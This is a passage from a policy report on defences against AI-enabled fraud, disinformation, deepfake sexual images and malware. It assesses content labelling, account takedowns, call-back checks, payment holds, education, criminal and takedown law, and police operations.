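A company that distributes content can control how it is labeled and recommended without controlling the model that generated it. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and they make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

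The low share doesn't prove that the policy works, since most new music by unknown artists gets few listeners anyway. But Deezer is well placed to use detection because it sees every upload and receives so many AI tracks that most flags can be correct even if the detector makes some mistakes. In 2025, up to 85 percent of streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the count, usually to collect royalties. A service can also refuse to pay for fake streams, regardless of who or what made the music.

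Social networks can likewise remove groups of fake accounts by looking for shared devices, synchronized posting and other signs of coordination. These signs remain useful when a model writes each post differently. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Misinformation fell afterwards, including among users who had followed the removed accounts and stayed on the platform. The attack itself may have changed what people shared, and most of the removed accounts belonged to real people, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI-run networks.

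Removing accounts also works only temporarily if the people behind them can easily open new ones. Phone verification and limits on new accounts make this harder, but they burden honest users and can endanger people who need anonymity.

### Call-backs, payment delays and public education

A call-back check means hanging up and ringing the person on a number obtained earlier. It works even against a perfect voice clone because the scammer usually controls only the incoming call. In the Arup fraud, every participant in the video call except the victim was fake, according to the Assembly Committee. A call to the real finance director would probably have exposed the fraud. Companies can make the check compulsory for large transfers or changes to bank details, so employees don't have to judge whether a voice sounds real. There are few good measurements of how much fraud call-backs prevent.

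Payment delays give banks and victims time to notice a fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Money is much easier to recover before it leaves the receiving account. In 2023, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop transfers worth $758 million and froze $538 million, or 71 percent. Victims reported those cases in time for the team to act, so the rate for all fraud is much lower.

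Both measures work less well against investment fraud, which caused most of the AI-linked losses reported to the FBI. A victim who has trusted a scammer for months may reassure the bank that the payment is genuine. Longer delays would catch more of these payments but also hold up house purchases and wages.

Education has had smaller measured effects. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a California health system over eight months. Employees who received training had a failure rate only 1.7 percent lower than those who didn't. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation techniques, which improved their ability to recognize the techniques by about 5 percent. The study didn't measure whether viewers later resisted real propaganda. Teaching a simple action, such as calling back before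 sending money, may be more useful than teaching people to spot fakes, because the action still works when generators improve.

### Criminal and takedown law

Laws against harmful conduct apply no matter how someone made the material. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

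In a 2024 survey cited by the Assembly Committee, more than 60 percent of the sexual or intimate deepfakes that students knew of at their schools had spread through social media, which suggests how much a takedown duty could cover. The rest may have spread through channels harder to police, such as private messages. The Act covers publication and threats to publish, so someone who makes an image but never shares it or threatens to doesn't break the law. Civil liberties groups also warn that platforms may remove lawful pictures to meet the deadline.

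Authorities can also act against services that make the images. San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of "nudification" sites that, according to the lawsuit, received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. By June 2025, his office reported that ten of them were offline or no longer accessible in California. Closing a site removes an easy way for schoolchildren to make these images, even if only temporarily.

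British law has treated realistic computer-made images of child sexual abuse much like photographs since the 1990s. In October 2024, a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offenses that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. In February 2025, the government proposed also making it a crime to make, possess or supply AI tools designed to produce such material, with up to five years in prison. A ban on possession can apply to a model on a private computer, though police still need a reason to search the computer.

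Investigators often find offenders through the material they distribute, so an offender who shares nothing is much harder to find. Operation Cumberland, led by Danish police with Europol's support, began with a man who ran an online platform for AI-generated abuse material. By late February 2025, investigators had identified 273 suspects and police had made 25 arrests.

The US communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. A telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million and agreed to stricter checks on callers.

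Action against malware services has had mixed results. Uren reports that Operation Endgame, an international police effort, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to the SocGholish network in June 2026. Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites that the network had used to spread malware. But of the services disrupted in earlier rounds, SystemBC returned within three months, Bumblebee within five and DanaBot within six. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. Takedowns still delay criminals and make them trust one another less. They also affect every customer of a service, whichever AI model the customer uses.

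### Where defenders have the advantage

Defenders are better placed against malicious code than against persuasion or synthetic media, because a software fix is permanent and a company can send it to millions of machines. But attackers can search for organizations that have not installed it. AI could therefore make well-run networks safer and poorly run ones easier targets, and an average across all networks would not show either change.

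No permanent fix can stop fraudsters, but they have to collect the money, so payment controls can reduce losses even when the message or voice is perfect. These controls may not reduce the number of attempts, since a local model makes each one almost free. If 10,000 messages cost $20 to send and bring in $2,000, a defense that prevents half the losses still leaves the scammer with a $980 profit and a reason to continue.

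Defenders have fewer points at which they can counter political persuasion, though attackers still have to find an audience. Platforms can remove fake accounts, and opponents can answer false claims, but most persuasive speech is legal and governments have good reasons not to police it.

Victims of fake sexual images have the weakest defenses. An image can humiliate the person in it even if nobody believes it is real, so detectors and "AI-generated" labels help little. The harm begins as soon as a classmate sees the picture, so a platform that removes it within 48 hours may act too late.
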